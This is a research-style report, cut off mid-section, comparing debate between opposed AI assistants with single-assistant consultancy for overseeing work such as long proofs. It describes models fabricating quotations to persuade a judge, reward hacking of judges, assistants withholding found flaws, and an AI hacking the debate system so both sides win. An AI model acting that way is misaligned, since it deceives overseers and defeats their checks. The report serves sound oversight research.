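# Opposed AI assistants versus a single trusted assistant in oversight

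## Why an overseer needs AI help, and what trusting the helper means

Scalable oversight is the part of AI safety research on how people can supervise AI systems whose work they cannot fully judge. Many proposals give an AI assistant to the overseer, who must accept or reject the AI's work. The overseer may be a person or a weaker model standing in for one. The assistant knows more or reasons better than the overseer, which makes its help useful but also makes bad help hard to recognise. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed addressing this problem by having two AI systems argue against each other before a human judge, so that each gains by exposing the other's errors. Researchers have since compared debate with simpler arrangements in which the overseer hears from a single assistant, and much of the comparison depends on how far the overseer has to trust any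 assistant.

### One step in a long proof

Suppose an AI system has written a two-hundred-step proof of a new theorem. Step 112 applies a published theorem to a group (an algebraic structure) constructed forty steps earlier. The published theorem holds only for linear groups, which are groups that can be represented as matrices. The overseer, a mathematician from a neighbouring field, must mark step 112 valid or invalid but cannot tell whether the group is linear. Finding out would take a week of reading in an unfamiliar literature.

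Something similar happened in February 2026, when OpenAI posted its models' attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* says the company first believed its proof for problem 2 was likely correct, but changed its mind after the official commentary and further analysis by outside mathematicians. Scientific American reported that experts were questioning several credible-looking solutions almost as soon as they could read them, and that proper vetting would take days.

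Proof assistants, programs that verify every inference in a formal proof, take over part of this work. *On Rare Nonresonant Regions and Subdiffusive Transport* (2026) expects machine-written proofs to arrive already checked this way, and regards such checking as exceptionally strong assurance that the formal theorem follows from its formal assumptions. The check doesn't establish that the formal version faithfully captures the original informal argument. For that, the paper suggests isolating manageable pieces of a long proof and rederiving them, possibly with AI help, so someone still has to look at step 112. Plenty of AI work, such as a summary of a long document or open-ended research, has no formal version at all.

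### Rewarding results and rewarding steps

Developers commonly train reasoning models with two kinds of feedback. In outcome supervision, a checker compares the final answer with the known one, and the whole solution receives a single score. Process supervision scores each step separately. *VeriGate* (2026), a paper on combining the two, describes outcome rewards as reliable wherever the checker is trustworthy, but sparse, because a single score doesn't show which steps helped.

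A model can also reach the right answer through wrong steps. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind, 2022) compared the two kinds of feedback on grade-school problems and found similar rates of wrong final answers. But among solutions that reached the right answer, human annotators found a mistaken step in 12.4% of those from a model trained only on final answers, compared with 3.8% for a model trained with human step labels.

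In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI applied process supervision to harder mathematics. Human labellers marked some 800,000 steps as positive, negative or neutral, and the researchers trained a model to predict the marks. The model scored a whole solution by multiplying together the probabilities it gave each step of being correct. Two hundred steps with a 99% chance each score about 13%, so even slight doubt about each step gives a long proof a low score. Lightman and colleagues also observe that, without an easily checked final answer, judging a solution amounts to finding its first mistake. The overseer of the two-hundred-step proof faces this task because there is no answer key.

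Whoever labels the steps needs to understand the task, though, as Uesato and colleagues point out. That is easy for grade-school arithmetic but difficult for step 112. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026) note in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* that human labelling is also hard to scale. A common automatic substitute is Monte Carlo estimation, in which a model finishes the solution many times from a given step and the method counts how often it reaches the right answer. This takes a lot of compute, and the estimates can fail to reflect whether the step itself is correct. The method also needs a known right answer, which a new theorem lacks.

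So the overseer asks an AI for an opinion on the step. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the debate proposal, argued that a person who cannot judge a proposed action alone should ask the AI, or a separate AI, to point out the action's flaws. It compared the person to a jury listening to expert witnesses.

### Ability and aim

Suppose the assistant reports that step 112 is valid, and the overseer marks it valid based only on that report. The overseer is then trusting the assistant, which means assuming that it can tell whether the step is valid and that it aims to report correctly. A model's "aim" here means what its training has shaped its outputs to achieve, and implies nothing about an inner life.

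An AI assistant can fail through lack of ability even when its aims are good. Sun (2026), in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification*, built an AI checker that rewrites each step of a proof in finer detail and must support every outside theorem it uses. Sun ran it on 21 proofs, most of them from First Proof, whose correctness experts had already settled. The checker rejected all ten flawed proofs but also failed to verify three valid ones. One of these treated a certain group as linear, as specialists in that area do by convention. The underlying model lacked knowledge of the convention, would not add the missing condition, and could not complete step 112. An assistant with that gap would lead the overseer to reject a valid step, although nobody had built it to mislead. Lack of knowledge can also lead an assistant to accept a flawed proof. When Sun had a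 model judge each proof as a whole, it passed two of the ten flawed proofs, both of which presented unfamiliar and incorrect mathematics in a rigorous-looking form.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) describes an unreliable expert as one that has access to the truth but may not report it accurately. An assistant with the ability but not the aim fits this description. It could establish that the group in step 112 is not linear and still call the step valid, because approving reports have earned it more reward.

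A training study at Google DeepMind comes close to showing this. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) rewarded a model for classifying mathematical solutions as right or wrong, and it learned to do so accurately. In a separate run, they rewarded the same starting model for persuading a deliberately weakened judge that a solution was wrong. It learned to bluff, fabricating quotations and falsely claiming that the solution's author had misread the problem. Because the runs were separate, they do not show a model hiding a verdict it had already reached.

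The distinction matters because the remedies differ. Teaching the assistant more group theory fixes ignorance of a convention, but it doesn't help when the assistant's reward favours approval, and it may make the misreports more convincing. Test scores are of limited help in telling the two problems apart. A high score on steps with known answers shows that the assistant could and did report correctly where the overseer was able to check, but the overseer cannot check step 112.

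### The arrangements

In the experiments, a judge plays the overseer, and researchers vary what the judge hears. The main arrangements, applied to step 112, are as follows.

| Arrangement | Who speaks | What the judge sees | What earns reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | No assistant | The proof, including step 112 | There is no assistant to reward |
| Assigned consultancy | One consultant, with its side ("valid" or "invalid") set by coin toss | The proof and the consultant's case | The judge's belief in the assigned side |
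| Open consultancy | One consultant, which picks its own side | The proof and the consultant's case | The judge's belief in the chosen side |
| Two advocates | One assistant for "valid", one for "invalid" | The proof and both cases | For each advocate, the judge's belief in its side |
| Critic against defender | The model that wrote the proof, then a critic | The proof and the critique | Acceptance for the defender, rejection for the critic |
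| The same with a rebuttal | Defender, critic, defender again | The proof, the critique and the reply | As in the row above |

"Judge alone" can mean either of two baselines, and the difference affects how one should read a paper's results. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (Kenton, Siegel and colleagues, 2024), the judge answers the question unaided. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) separates that baseline from one in which the judge sees a stronger model's answer, with no argument attached, and is asked whether it is correct. Step 112 calls for the second kind of assessment, since the proof already exists.

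Assigned consultancy comes from Michael and colleagues, whose judge could question the consultant and chose when to stop. The coin toss represents a worst case of training on human approval, in which raters who cannot tell true from false end up rewarding whatever sounds true. It also makes the consultant equally likely to argue for the right or wrong answer, so a judge who always defers is right half the time. Michael and colleagues did not intend it as a way of getting advice.

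Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, objected that assigned consultancy is a weak baseline for anyone who wants to know how best to use an untrusted expert. In his version, the consultant picks a side and justifies it, and its reward is the probability that the judge assigns to that side. If the true side is easier to argue convincingly, training pushes the consultant towards picking it. After training, the overseer takes the consultant's pick as the answer, whereas in assigned consultancy the overseer follows the judge's verdict. Kenton et al. (2024) tested a looser version under the same name. They trained no consultant, kept only the assigned consultancies in which the side matched the answer the model gave when asked directly, and still had the judge decide.

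With two advocates, the arrangement becomes debate as Irving and colleagues defined it. Both assistants see the question and state an answer, they take turns making short statements, and the judge names a winner. The reward is zero-sum, so one assistant gains what the other loses, and the hope is that this competition favours honesty. Most experiments assign each assistant a side, but in the "open debate" of the 2024 study, one assistant argues for the answer it would have given anyway and the other must oppose it.

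Michael and colleagues scored their human debaters by the base-2 logarithm of the probability that the judge finally placed on their answer. The judge's own score was log₂(*p*) − 0.05*t*, where *p* is the probability given to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge chose to continue. Misplaced confidence therefore lowers the judge's score heavily, while each decision to continue lowers it slightly. A judge who continues twice and ends at 80% on the correct answer scores about −0.42, compared with about −2.42 for ending at 80% on the wrong answer.

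On a yes-or-no question such as step 112, a critic and a defender can resemble two advocates, except that the defender wrote the proof, whereas the advocates may have had no part in it. In training, the defender's reward therefore shapes how it writes the next proof. In the 2026 study, Kenton and colleagues had the judge vote eight times on each solution. The defender received the fraction *r* of votes in its favour and the critic received 1 − *r*, so six favourable votes out of eight gave the defender 0.75 and the critic 0.25. That critic is rewarded only for votes against the solution, even when the solution is right. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the critic may instead agree with the defender, and both can win or lose, so it is closer to a second checker than to an opponent.

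Rebuttals vary as well. The 2026 DeepMind version gives the defender one reply to the critique, and that reply gets the same reward as the original solution. Elasky and colleagues have both sides speak at the same time in each of two rounds, so neither gets the last word. They compare this with an openings-only version, in which the judge sees just the answer and the critic's initial position.

### Debate without a judge

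A separate line of research also uses the name "debate". In it, several models answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. They then reach a consensus or take a majority vote, as the *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving* (2025) describes. No overseer weighs the arguments, and no agent gains from another's mistake. *Debate or Vote* (2025) attributes most of the improvement to the vote, so the discussion itself may contribute little. For one small model, voting alone raised average accuracy over seven tests from 72% to 77%. If most of the models misjudge the group in step 112 in the same way, a vote confirms the error. This research therefore provides little evidence about whether opposed assistants help a weaker judge, and "debate" from here on means the kind with a judge.

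### One verdict, or a reward

The overseer may want help only with a single decision about step 112. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) observes that a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is already in something like a consultancy. A developer may instead use the verdict as a training reward, so that the model writes more of whatever the judge accepts. Irving and colleagues designed debate for this second use. After training, the model can give its answer without a debate.

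A judge can be accurate enough to give separate verdicts but dangerous to use in training. For example, a judge might wrongly accept the 5% of invalid steps that cite a famous theorem by name. Over a set of separate verdicts, its error rate on invalid steps is 5%. If the same verdicts are used to train a model, the error rate climbs, because the model produces more of the invalid steps that earn reward, which are the ones that cite famous theorems. Exploiting systematic errors in a reward is called reward hacking, or judge hacking when the errors are a judge's.

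Most experiments have measured verdicts from models that were not trained in the protocol. Kenton and colleagues stated in 2024 that they used such tests as a proxy, because the theory of debate offers guarantees only for debaters whose training on the judge's signal has converged. Using the verdict as a training reward also changes the consequences of the judge's mistakes. Elasky and colleagues argue that rejecting a sound step then only withholds credit from good work, while accepting a flawed one teaches the model that flawed reasoning is rewarded.

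## What changes when a second, opposed assistant is added

An adviser who reports nothing false can still mislead an overseer by choosing which evidence to gather. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) gives the example of a prosecutor who wants a judge to convict. The prosecutor chooses which tests to run and which witnesses to question, but the law requires an honest report of all findings.

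### One adviser who gains from acceptance

The courtroom numbers also apply to proof steps. Suppose that 30 in every 100 steps like step 112 are sound, and that the judge accepts a step whenever its chance of being sound is at least 50%. Without help, the judge rejects all 100 steps and is right on 70 of them. An adviser that gains from every acceptance then chooses a check, runs it on each step and reports the results truthfully. A check that separated sound steps from unsound ones would produce only 30 acceptances. The adviser can get 60 with a weaker check that all 30 sound steps and 30 of the 70 unsound steps pass, because a step that passes then has a 50% chance of being sound. For step 112, it might test for a property that all linear groups and some other groups have.

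The judge accepts all 60 steps that pass, although half of them are unsound. This happens even though the judge in Kamenica and Gentzkow's model knows how and why the prosecutor designed the investigation, and applies Bayes' rule correctly. The chance that a passing step is sound is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7), which is exactly 50%. A slightly laxer check would push that chance below the judge's threshold, and the adviser would lose all 60 acceptances, while a stricter check would lose only some of them.

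The advised judge is right about 70 steps in 100 (40 correct rejections and 30 correct acceptances), the same as a judge with no adviser. But the unaided judge wrongly rejects 30 sound steps, while the advised judge wrongly accepts 30 unsound ones, which is more harmful if the verdicts are then used to train a model.

*Quantifying Theoretical AI Alignment Guarantees* (Yachbes and Tardos, 2026) establishes a limit on how much an AI adviser can help a judge, even when the judge has many steps to assess. In the paper's model, the truth is a string of *n* bits. The judge scores a point for each bit guessed correctly, and the adviser scores a point for each bit the judge guesses to be 1. If each bit represents a proof step and 1 means "valid", the model describes an overseer whose assistant gains from approval. If the judge would get *R*₀ bits right on average from prior knowledge alone, an adviser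 playing its own best strategy raises that average to at most (*n* + *R*₀)/2. The adviser therefore closes at most half the gap between *R*₀ and a perfect score, and the judge's average never exceeds 1.5 times *R*₀.

For a 200-step proof in which each step has a 30% chance of being sound, *R*₀ is 140 and the ceiling is 170, but the judge may score far below the ceiling. Yachbes and Tardos prove that the judge gains nothing over *R*₀ if the soundness of each step is independent of the others, because the adviser can repeat the weak check on every step separately. The judge then marks 120 steps valid when about 60 are, and averages 140 correct.

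Dependence between steps helps the judge, because evidence about one step is also evidence about the others, so the adviser can no longer hold the judge's belief about each step at 50%. In a six-bit example, the judge's average rises from 3.1 to 3.9 correct bits. The gain is small when the dependence is weak. If every combination of sound and unsound steps is at least 95% as likely as it would be under independence, the judge of a 200-step proof gains at most ten correct marks.

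These figures make a real assistant look better than it is, because the adviser in the model never falsifies a result, whereas a language model can. In Google DeepMind's 2026 training study, a critic learned to fabricate quotations.

### An adviser who gains from rejection

Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016), in *Bayesian persuasion with multiple senders and rich signal spaces*, brought a defence attorney into the same courtroom. Alone, the defence attorney would investigate nothing, because the judge acquits by default. With both attorneys present, the only equilibrium is full disclosure. (An equilibrium is a situation in which neither side can gain by changing what it does. The result covers equilibria in which neither side randomises.)

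The judge accepts all 60 steps that passed the weak check, so an adviser that gains from rejection loses nothing by running a decisive check, which turns 30 acceptances into rejections. If the judge were instead rejecting a group of steps because it believed each had a 40% chance of being sound, the adviser that gains from acceptance would run the decisive check and get 40% of them accepted. Whenever the judge is uncertain, one of the two advisers gains by revealing more, and neither can withdraw what the other has shown. Disclosure therefore stops only when the judge knows which steps are sound, which raises the judge's score from 70 to 100.

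The attorneys care about the verdict, which flips at a threshold. Suppose instead that an assistant's reward is exactly proportional to the judge's belief in its side. A rational judge's belief after seeing evidence is, on average, the same as before, so an assistant that doesn't yet know how the evidence will come out expects no gain from revealing it. Gentzkow and Kamenica note that with two opposed senders and rewards of this kind, any amount of disclosure is an equilibrium, including none. Experiments on debate often reward assistants according to the judge's belief. If the assistants already know the answer, the one on the true side has a reason to reveal evidence, because it can expect the evidence to help it.

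Full disclosure also needs two senders with equal access to the evidence. In *Competition in Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) call the relevant condition "Blackwell-connected", meaning that each sender can add any further information the senders could have provided together, whatever the others have revealed. They prove that if the condition holds, rivals with any preferences never reveal less than they would by colluding, and that if it fails, competition is worse than collusion for some preferences.

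Their example of failure involves two drug companies. Each drug has a 20% chance of being highly effective. Half of the consumers buy whichever drug looks better, and the other half buy that drug only if they think it is more than 50% likely to be highly effective. Each company can publish trials of its own drug or publish nothing. If both publish, each sells to 34% of consumers, and if neither does, each sells to 25%. If only one publishes, it sells to 20% and its rival sells to 40%. Each company therefore sells more by publishing nothing, whatever the other does, so neither publishes and consumers learn nothing. Once each company can also run trials of its rival's drug, each has a reason to publish the rival's results, and full disclosure becomes an equilibrium.

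A critic facing a defender may be like a drug company that can't test its rival's product. The defender wrote the proof and may have worked out facts about the group in step 112 that the critic can't. Opposing the defender gives the critic a reason to reveal those facts but doesn't help it work them out.

Shared interests also weaken the result. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) imagine a trial about whether the CIA obtained a confession lawfully, in which both attorneys also want to keep the truth from terrorist organisations. When that shared concern has a weight of 16 and winning the verdict has a weight of 1, the judge's belief can settle anywhere below 25% or above 75%. When the shared concern's weight is above 25, neither attorney wants to reveal anything.

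An earlier form of the argument deals with advisers who hold evidence they can withhold but can't fake. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1985) showed that full disclosure follows if, whatever the truth is, some adviser wants the judge to know it. One advocate for "valid" and one for "invalid" meet this condition. A well-informed judge who understands what an adviser is after may not need competition at all, because they can treat missing evidence as a bad sign. For a less sophisticated judge, competition is not enough in general, but sufficiently opposed interests reduce how much the judge has to know. An overseer who can't evaluate step 112 is in this second position, which is why the two assistants should be opposed.

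### When the judge has time for only part of the evidence

A judge who can't read everything gains little from full disclosure. Heckett and Conitzer (2025), in *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate*, asked what opposition can still achieve when each side may show only a few items. In their running example, a politician wants to know whether minimum wage rises have tended to accompany higher or lower productivity. Two economists with opposite agendas each supply four historical cases, and the politician checks all eight. One economist has 32 genuine cases to choose from and the other has 8. Both can easily find four, so the politician learns nothing from the fact that they did.

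The politician can get round this by adding an arbitrary demand, such as a preference for countries with seven letters in their names. The economist with more cases is more likely to have some that fit. In a general version of the rule, the politician announces a random ranking of everything the economists could submit, and the higher-ranked submission wins. If each economist submitted a single case, the one with eight of the 40 cases would win 20% of the time, and the politician would err. If each submits a set of four, the economist with 32 cases can assemble 35,960 sets and the other only 70, so the error rate drops to about 0.2%.

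So the judge doesn't have to see everything but does have to design the contest well, which can be hard. Heckett and Conitzer prove that even deciding whether an error-free rule exists is NP-complete, so there is no known fast way to do it. Their low error rates also require the right side to have many more checkable arguments than the wrong side. In mathematics, the right side may have only one. For example, the whole case against step 112 could be that the group isn't linear, and a rule that measures how many arguments each side has would miss it.

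### The original argument for debate

The persuasion models assume that no one can present false evidence. Irving and colleagues wanted a method for assistants that argue in ordinary language and can say anything, so they needed a replacement for that assumption. Their central claim is that in a zero-sum debate "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". They present this as an empirical claim, which might be true for some questions and judges and false for others.

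"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of choosing a holiday destination. One assistant proposes Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first says the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second answers that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. A judge who stopped after any of the first three statements might have felt confident and been wrong. The debate should continue until one assistant no longer expects another statement to change the judge's mind, and resigns.

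The exchange also shows how a debate can be short when the full case is long. A complete comparison of Alaska and Bali would cover topics such as beaches, temperatures and prices, with replies to each point and replies to those replies. The debate follows only one line of these arguments. If both assistants pick their strongest point at every turn, the outcome of that line is evidence of how the others would have gone, much as an amateur can learn which of two Go professionals is stronger by watching one game and counting the score. For the same reason, an assistant can win by exposing one false statement by its opponent, and the judge has to ignore the opponent's other points, however appealing.

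Irving and colleagues support the claim with an analogy from complexity theory, which sorts problems by the computing resources they require. They replace the human judge with a computer program that has to run quickly. Working alone, the program can settle the problems in a class called P. If one assistant gives it an answer to check, it can settle those in NP, whose solutions may be hard to find but are quick to verify. If two opposed assistants play perfectly, and the number of turns can grow moderately with the size of the question, it can settle everything in PSPACE, a class that includes problems needing a modest amount of memory but possibly an astronomical amount of time. For example, suppose the question is how many primes there are below 2²⁰, or about a million. One assistant states the total and the count for the lower half, which together imply a count for the upper half. If the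 total is false, at least one of those counts must be false too, and the opponent picks a false one to challenge. They split that half again, and after twenty splits they are arguing about a single number, which the judge tests for primality. The first assistant therefore loses if it lied about the total, but can't be beaten if it told the truth.

The paper presents these only as analogies, since nobody expects a trained model to play perfectly and human judgment isn't a fixed program. They do show that a weak judge need not limit what a debate can settle.

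"AI Safety via Debate" reports one machine experiment, which used images of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the pixels revealed by two players, one honest and one lying. Each player named a digit, and then they took turns revealing one pixel. With six pixels revealed, the honest player won on 88.9% of the images, whereas the same classifier recognised 59.4% from six pixels chosen at random. With four pixels, the figures were 85.2% and 48.2%. When the liar did not have to name its digit in advance, the honest player's success rate with six pixels fell to 74.4%.

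The baseline is randomly chosen pixels, so the experiment doesn't show what an opponent adds to a single helper who chooses pixels carefully. Successful lies were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues suspect the cause was the rule that players could reveal only pixels containing some ink, which kept the honest player from showing the judge the blank space that would have ruled out an 8.

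### What the guarantee covers

Complexity theorists call this type of contest a refereed game. In the definition in *Short Quantum Games*, one side argues for "yes" and the other for "no". The side arguing for the right answer must have a strategy that convinces the referee with high probability, no matter what the other side does. *Refereed delegation of computation* applies the idea to a weak computer that hands a calculation to several untrusted servers. The weak computer is certain to determine the correct answer as long as at least one server is honest, even if nobody knows in advance which one.

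*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) extends the guarantee to calculations that consult an oracle, a source of answers, such as human judgment, that the assistants can query but not inspect. In one of its protocols, if the claim is true and the assistant defending it plays honestly, the judge accepts the claim with probability at least 3/5, whatever the opponent does. If the claim is false and the opponent plays honestly, the judge accepts it with probability at most 2/5. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict can make the probability of error as small as desired. The number of oracle queries the judge makes does not increase with the length of the calculation, which suits an overseer with limited time, but it does increase with the square of a number that measures how much small changes in the oracle's answers can alter the result.

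With two opposed assistants, the overseer reaches the right verdict if at least one of them argues honestly and well, and doesn't need to know which one. An overseer who relies on a single assistant needs that assistant to be both capable and honest.

"And well" matters because an assistant that honestly argues that step 112 is invalid, but can't show why the group isn't linear, may lose to one that asserts that it is. The guarantee establishes only that a winning honest strategy exists, and training still has to produce an assistant that uses it. If both assistants believe the group is linear, neither disputes the step and the judge marks it valid.

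### A simple model of the reward gap

When the judge's verdicts train the defender, the important quantity is the reward gap, which is how much more often the judge accepts sound work than flawed work. The model below illustrates how this gap depends on the critic and the judge. It was made for this report and is not a published result.

If a piece of work contains a flaw, the critic finds it with probability *f* and, having found it, reports it with probability *m*. In every other case, including when the work is sound, the critic raises a spurious objection, because it is rewarded when the work is rejected. The judge upholds a real objection with probability *a* and a spurious one with probability *s*, and rejects the work if it upholds the objection.

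Sound work only ever faces spurious objections, so the judge rejects it with probability *s*. Flawed work faces a real objection with probability *mf* and a spurious one the rest of the time, so the judge rejects it with probability *mfa* + (1 − *mf*)*s*. Subtracting one from the other gives

reward gap = *m* × *f* × (*a* − *s*).

Suppose a critic always reports what it finds (*m* = 1) and finds 60% of flaws, and a judge upholds 80% of real objections and 20% of spurious ones. The judge then accepts 80% of sound work and 44% of flawed work, a gap of 0.36. If the flaws become harder to find and the critic catches only 10% of them, the judge accepts 74% of flawed work and the gap shrinks to 0.06. Training still pushes in the right direction, but the signal is much weaker, and telling the two acceptance rates apart with the same confidence would take about thirty times as many judged pieces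 of work.

A positive gap doesn't make the individual verdicts reliable. If only 30% of the work is sound, as in the courtroom numbers, then even with a gap of 0.36, more than half of what the judge accepts is flawed. The protocol is therefore less useful to an overseer who needs one decision about step 112 than to a developer running thousands of training episodes.

Because the formula is a product, strength in one factor can't make up for a failure in another. Even an excellent critic produces no gap if the judge upholds real and spurious objections equally often. If the judge upholds spurious ones more often, the gap is negative and training rewards flawed work.

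Opposition directly changes *m*. A critic that shares the defender's reward gains from acceptance, so it has a reason to withhold what it finds, which moves *m* and the gap towards zero. Rewarding the critic for rejection instead moves *m* towards 1, and in this way opposition substitutes for trust in the critic's aim. But the same incentive rewards spurious objections that succeed, which can raise *s*. If training made the critic persuasive enough to raise *s* from 0.2 to 0.5, the gap would halve from 0.36 to 0.18. A defender's rebuttal might lower *s* by answering spurious objections, but it might also lower *a* by explaining away real ones.

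In the model, an opposed critic can do worse than a helper that has no stake in rejection and stays silent unless it has found a real flaw. With such a helper, the judge accepts all sound work and rejects flawed work with probability *mfa*, so the gap is *mfa*. If the helper reports everything it finds, the gap in the example is 0.48, compared with 0.36 for the opposed critic, because the opposed critic raises false alarms. The quiet helper is the better choice as long as it reports more than (*a* − *s*)/*a* of the flaws it finds, here 75%. On these numbers, an overseer with good reason to trust a helper that far is better off without an opponent. But when a helper's aims are unknown, *m*, the share of found flaws that it reports, is the quantity the overseer is least able to observe.

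### The assumptions that replace trust

Using opposed assistants removes the need to assume that any particular assistant is honest, but it requires other assumptions, each of which affects part of the formula.

| Assumption | Part of the model | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|
| The assistants' aims are opposed | *m* | The critic finds flaws and leaves them out |
| The critic is about as capable as the defender | *f* and *a* | The critic misses flaws, or finds them and can't demonstrate them |
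| The assistants have separate blind spots | *f*, for the flaws this defender makes | Both assistants pass the same error |
| The judge can check the decisive evidence | *a* and *s* | Invented evidence works as well as real evidence |
| The judge can follow the argument | *a* − *s* | The more persuasive assistant wins, right or wrong |
| Honesty remains the winning strategy during training | All four quantities | The gap shrinks or reverses as the assistants learn |

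Two of these conflict. Irving and colleagues observe that if one assistant is too strong, it may be able to lie in ways that the other can't refute. They suggest self-play, in which copies of the same model take both sides, because copies are equally strong. But copies have also learned and missed the same things. A critic that finds 60% of flaws in general may find far fewer of those that a copy of itself has just written, and the formula needs the second figure. Even without shared gaps, equal strength isn't sufficient, because a defender can sometimes build an obfuscated argument, a false one whose flaw neither side can find with the effort available.

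An assistant can also undermine the zero-sum reward. Irving and colleagues consider one capable enough to hack the computer system that runs the debate so that both sides always win. Its opponent could win by reporting the attempt if their rewards were still opposed at that point. Advisers whose biases differ but are not opposite offer weaker protection even without such a hack.

Irving and colleagues are hopeful that a judge can handle technical material, but less hopeful that the judge can set aside existing beliefs. They imagine a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics that the judge has never studied. The assistants narrow their disagreement to one inference, which still contains words the judge doesn't know. If both accept that a certain construction is the left adjoint of a forgetful functor, that forgetful functors are unique and that left adjoints are unique,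 the judge can see that the construction is unique without understanding any of the terms. Irving and colleagues expect this to make readers uneasy, and ask whether an assistant might slip in a statement that only looks logical. They also worry about belief bias, people's tendency to judge an argument by whether they already agree with its conclusion, which could lead a judge to uphold a spurious objection because it sounds familiar.

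The persuasion models avoid this difficulty because their judge can process any amount of information without effort. Gentzkow and Kamenica (2016) say their results depend on this assumption, which prevents one sender from drowning out another with useless messages. A human overseer or a weaker model has limited attention, so an assistant that can't refute an objection may still be able to hide it among such messages.

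An overseer can test some of these assumptions by planting known errors in correct proofs, counting how many the critic finds, and measuring how often the judge upholds real and spurious objections. This gives estimates of *f*, *a* and *s* even if the overseer does not know the critic's goals. The estimates hold only for errors like the planted ones, which will tend to be kinds that people know how to recognise, and a defender under training can make other kinds.

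## Two advocates for rival answers compared with a single adviser

To test debate, researchers need questions that they can answer but the judge can't. They have one assistant defend an answer, or two assistants defend rival answers, and count how often the judge picks the correct answer. The experiments below did not train the assistants for these roles, so they show what a judge gains from hearing a second side but give only limited evidence of what happens when training rewards assistants for beating each other.

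### Debates about a story the judge has not read

The first attempts, which used one or two turns of argument about a reading passage, did not improve judges' accuracy. Michael and colleagues then tried longer debates, with people in the assistants' role. Of their 19 participants, 12 were members of a university debate team. The debaters read a science fiction story about 28,000 characters long. The judge, who had not read the story, chose between two answers to a hard question about it, using the debaters' arguments and short quotations that the software marked as genuine. Because the stories were fiction, judges had no outside knowledge to use, and most began by giving each answer about a 50% chance.

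Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% of the time after an assigned consultancy. Debates were also shorter, averaging 2.7 rounds compared with four for consultancies. Judges scored an average of −0.89 in debates and −1.24 in consultancies. The consultancy average was worse than the −1 a judge would get by assigning 50% to each answer and stopping immediately. Dishonest consultants fooled the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to draw out the key evidence, which an opponent would have had every reason to quote.

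The difference disappeared when GPT-4 took the assistants' place, with judges right 78% of the time in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was bad at lying, and judges questioning it in consultancy were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer but only 74% when it defended the right one. An opponent has little to expose when an adviser can't mislead the judge, and Michael and colleagues expected debate to matter more as models became better at deception.

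Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, with models arguing about the same kind of story. To make a model more persuasive, they had it write up to 16 drafts of each argument and had a second model pick the one most likely to persuade the judge. The table compares their results for the most persuasive version of the model with those from 2023.

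| Who argued and who judged | Judge without help | Assigned consultancy | Debate | Judge with the full story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023: people argued, people judged | about 50% | 74% | 84% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| 2023: GPT-4 argued, people judged | about 50% | 80% | 78% | 92.5% (estimate) |
| 2024: models argued, people judged | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% (estimate) |
| 2024: models argued, a model judged | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

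When the judges were models, more persuasive arguments made their judgments more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy. Selecting for persuasiveness gave debaters arguing for the right answer a growing advantage, but among consultants it mostly helped those arguing for the wrong one. At least for this task, the finding supports Irving and colleagues' claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, provided that someone is there to refute it. Letting human judges question the debaters did not change the judges' accuracy.

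### What the hidden story contributes

A judge who starts out guessing can gain from almost any genuine information, and in these experiments the judge could be sure that the quotations were genuine. That restores the persuasion models' assumption that nobody can present false evidence. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusions to settings with verified evidence. They point out that without it, the dishonest debater could make up a different story and the judge could not detect it.

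Part of the problem with step 112 resembles a hidden story. The facts about whether the group is linear may be in papers the overseer has no time to read, and a program can check that quotations from them are genuine. But the overseer already has the proof, and the difficulty may be following its argument rather than finding a passage.

In 2024, Kenton and colleagues compared debate with assigned consultancy across nine tasks, using 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro argued, and four models of different strengths judged. Debate beat assigned consultancy throughout. On the three tasks with an article hidden from the judge, debate also beat the judge's unaided answer, except with the weakest judge. Every judge did better still when it read the article.

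Five other text tasks, covering subjects such as mathematics, logic and science, gave the judge the same material as the debaters. Here the advantage over an unaided judge mostly disappeared:

- GPT-3.5 judged significantly better with a debate than without one.
- Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no reliable difference.
- Gemma 7B, the weakest judge, did worse with a debate.
- Gemini 1.5 Pro, judging debates between copies of itself, also did worse.

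A ninth task, which used images, also showed no reliable difference. Adding turns or giving the judge worked examples changed little, and having the judge reason step by step before answering tended to hurt performance.

Kenton and colleagues suspect that the judges had too little practice, because developers train models to answer questions far more than to weigh debates. If so, training them to judge might restore debate's advantage. The results also fit another explanation, that debate helps mainly by giving judges information they lack, and helps much less when judges have the information but can't use it.

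The format may also matter. These debates were free-form: the debaters could say what they liked within a word limit. In Irving and colleagues' example of counting primes, by contrast, each turn halves the dispute until the judge can check what remains. *Investigating the limits of free-form debate as a scalable oversight strategy* (Tan, Tsyplenkov and colleagues, 2026) is about the free-form version.

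### A consultant who must be wrong half the time

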